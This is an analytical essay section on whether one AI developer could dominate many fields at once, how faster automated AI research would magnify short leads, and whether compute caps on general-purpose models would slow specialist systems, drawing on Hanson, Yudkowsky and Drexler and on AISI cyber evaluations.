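Drexler's report suggests watching the automation of AI research as an early sign of faster progress in general. If he and the AI Futures Project are right that other fields depend on this automation, it should give more warning than success in any particular application.

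### Whether one developer can lead in many fields

Suppose five equally good developers compete in five fields. If the winner in each field is independent of the others, the chance that one developer wins all five is 1 in 625. If the best general model wins in every field, one developer is certain to win all five.

The collected debate includes Hanson's 2008 list of factors that make the winner of a technological race more or less dominant. A leader gains more when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when each win provides resources for the next. It gains less when information leaks to rivals, everyone uses the same standards and firms need one another's products. He thought the inventors of farming and industry had dominated less than the earliest forms of life partly because the inventors' ideas leaked more.

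Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the best model in one of the fields they care about is often near the top in the others. But their leads have been short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 did about as well as the first version of Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated attack. In 2025, open models were less than a year behind frontier models on cyber tasks. Specialist teams still clearly lead some fields, including chess and protein structure.

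The faster progress is, the larger the advantage a developer gets from a lead of a given number of months. If the length of tasks a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for cybersecurity, a developer seven months ahead can handle tasks nearly three times as long as its rival can. If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make them 128 times as long. So even if Hanson is right about how quickly ideas have spread so far, Yudkowsky could be right about what would happen if progress became much faster.

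### Limits on general-purpose models

Governments could limit general-purpose models by capping the computing power used to train them. A cap would slow AI progress in a particular field less if specialized systems in that field can improve without general-purpose models.

A cap on computing set for frontier models wouldn't directly affect many specialist systems. AlphaFold 2 and the small clinical models that hospitals train need only a tiny fraction of the computing that a frontier model does. A company that could no longer adapt a general model would have to pay more to build a specialist system, but it would still do so in any field worth the price, provided such a system could do the job.

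But many recent specialist systems, including NVIDIA's contest system and the finalists in DARPA's cybersecurity contest, depend on general models. A limit on new general models would slow the next generation of them. It wouldn't remove existing models, and anyone can keep adapting the open ones.

Yudkowsky has called for international limits on large clusters of AI chips. If dangerous abilities mostly come from general models, such limits would slow progress in many fields at once. The retrospective points out that they would also push researchers towards better algorithms, which might eventually achieve the same results with less computing. If Hanson and Drexler are closer to the truth, more of the danger would come from ordinary-sized systems built for one purpose. A government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would then need rules for those fields as well.
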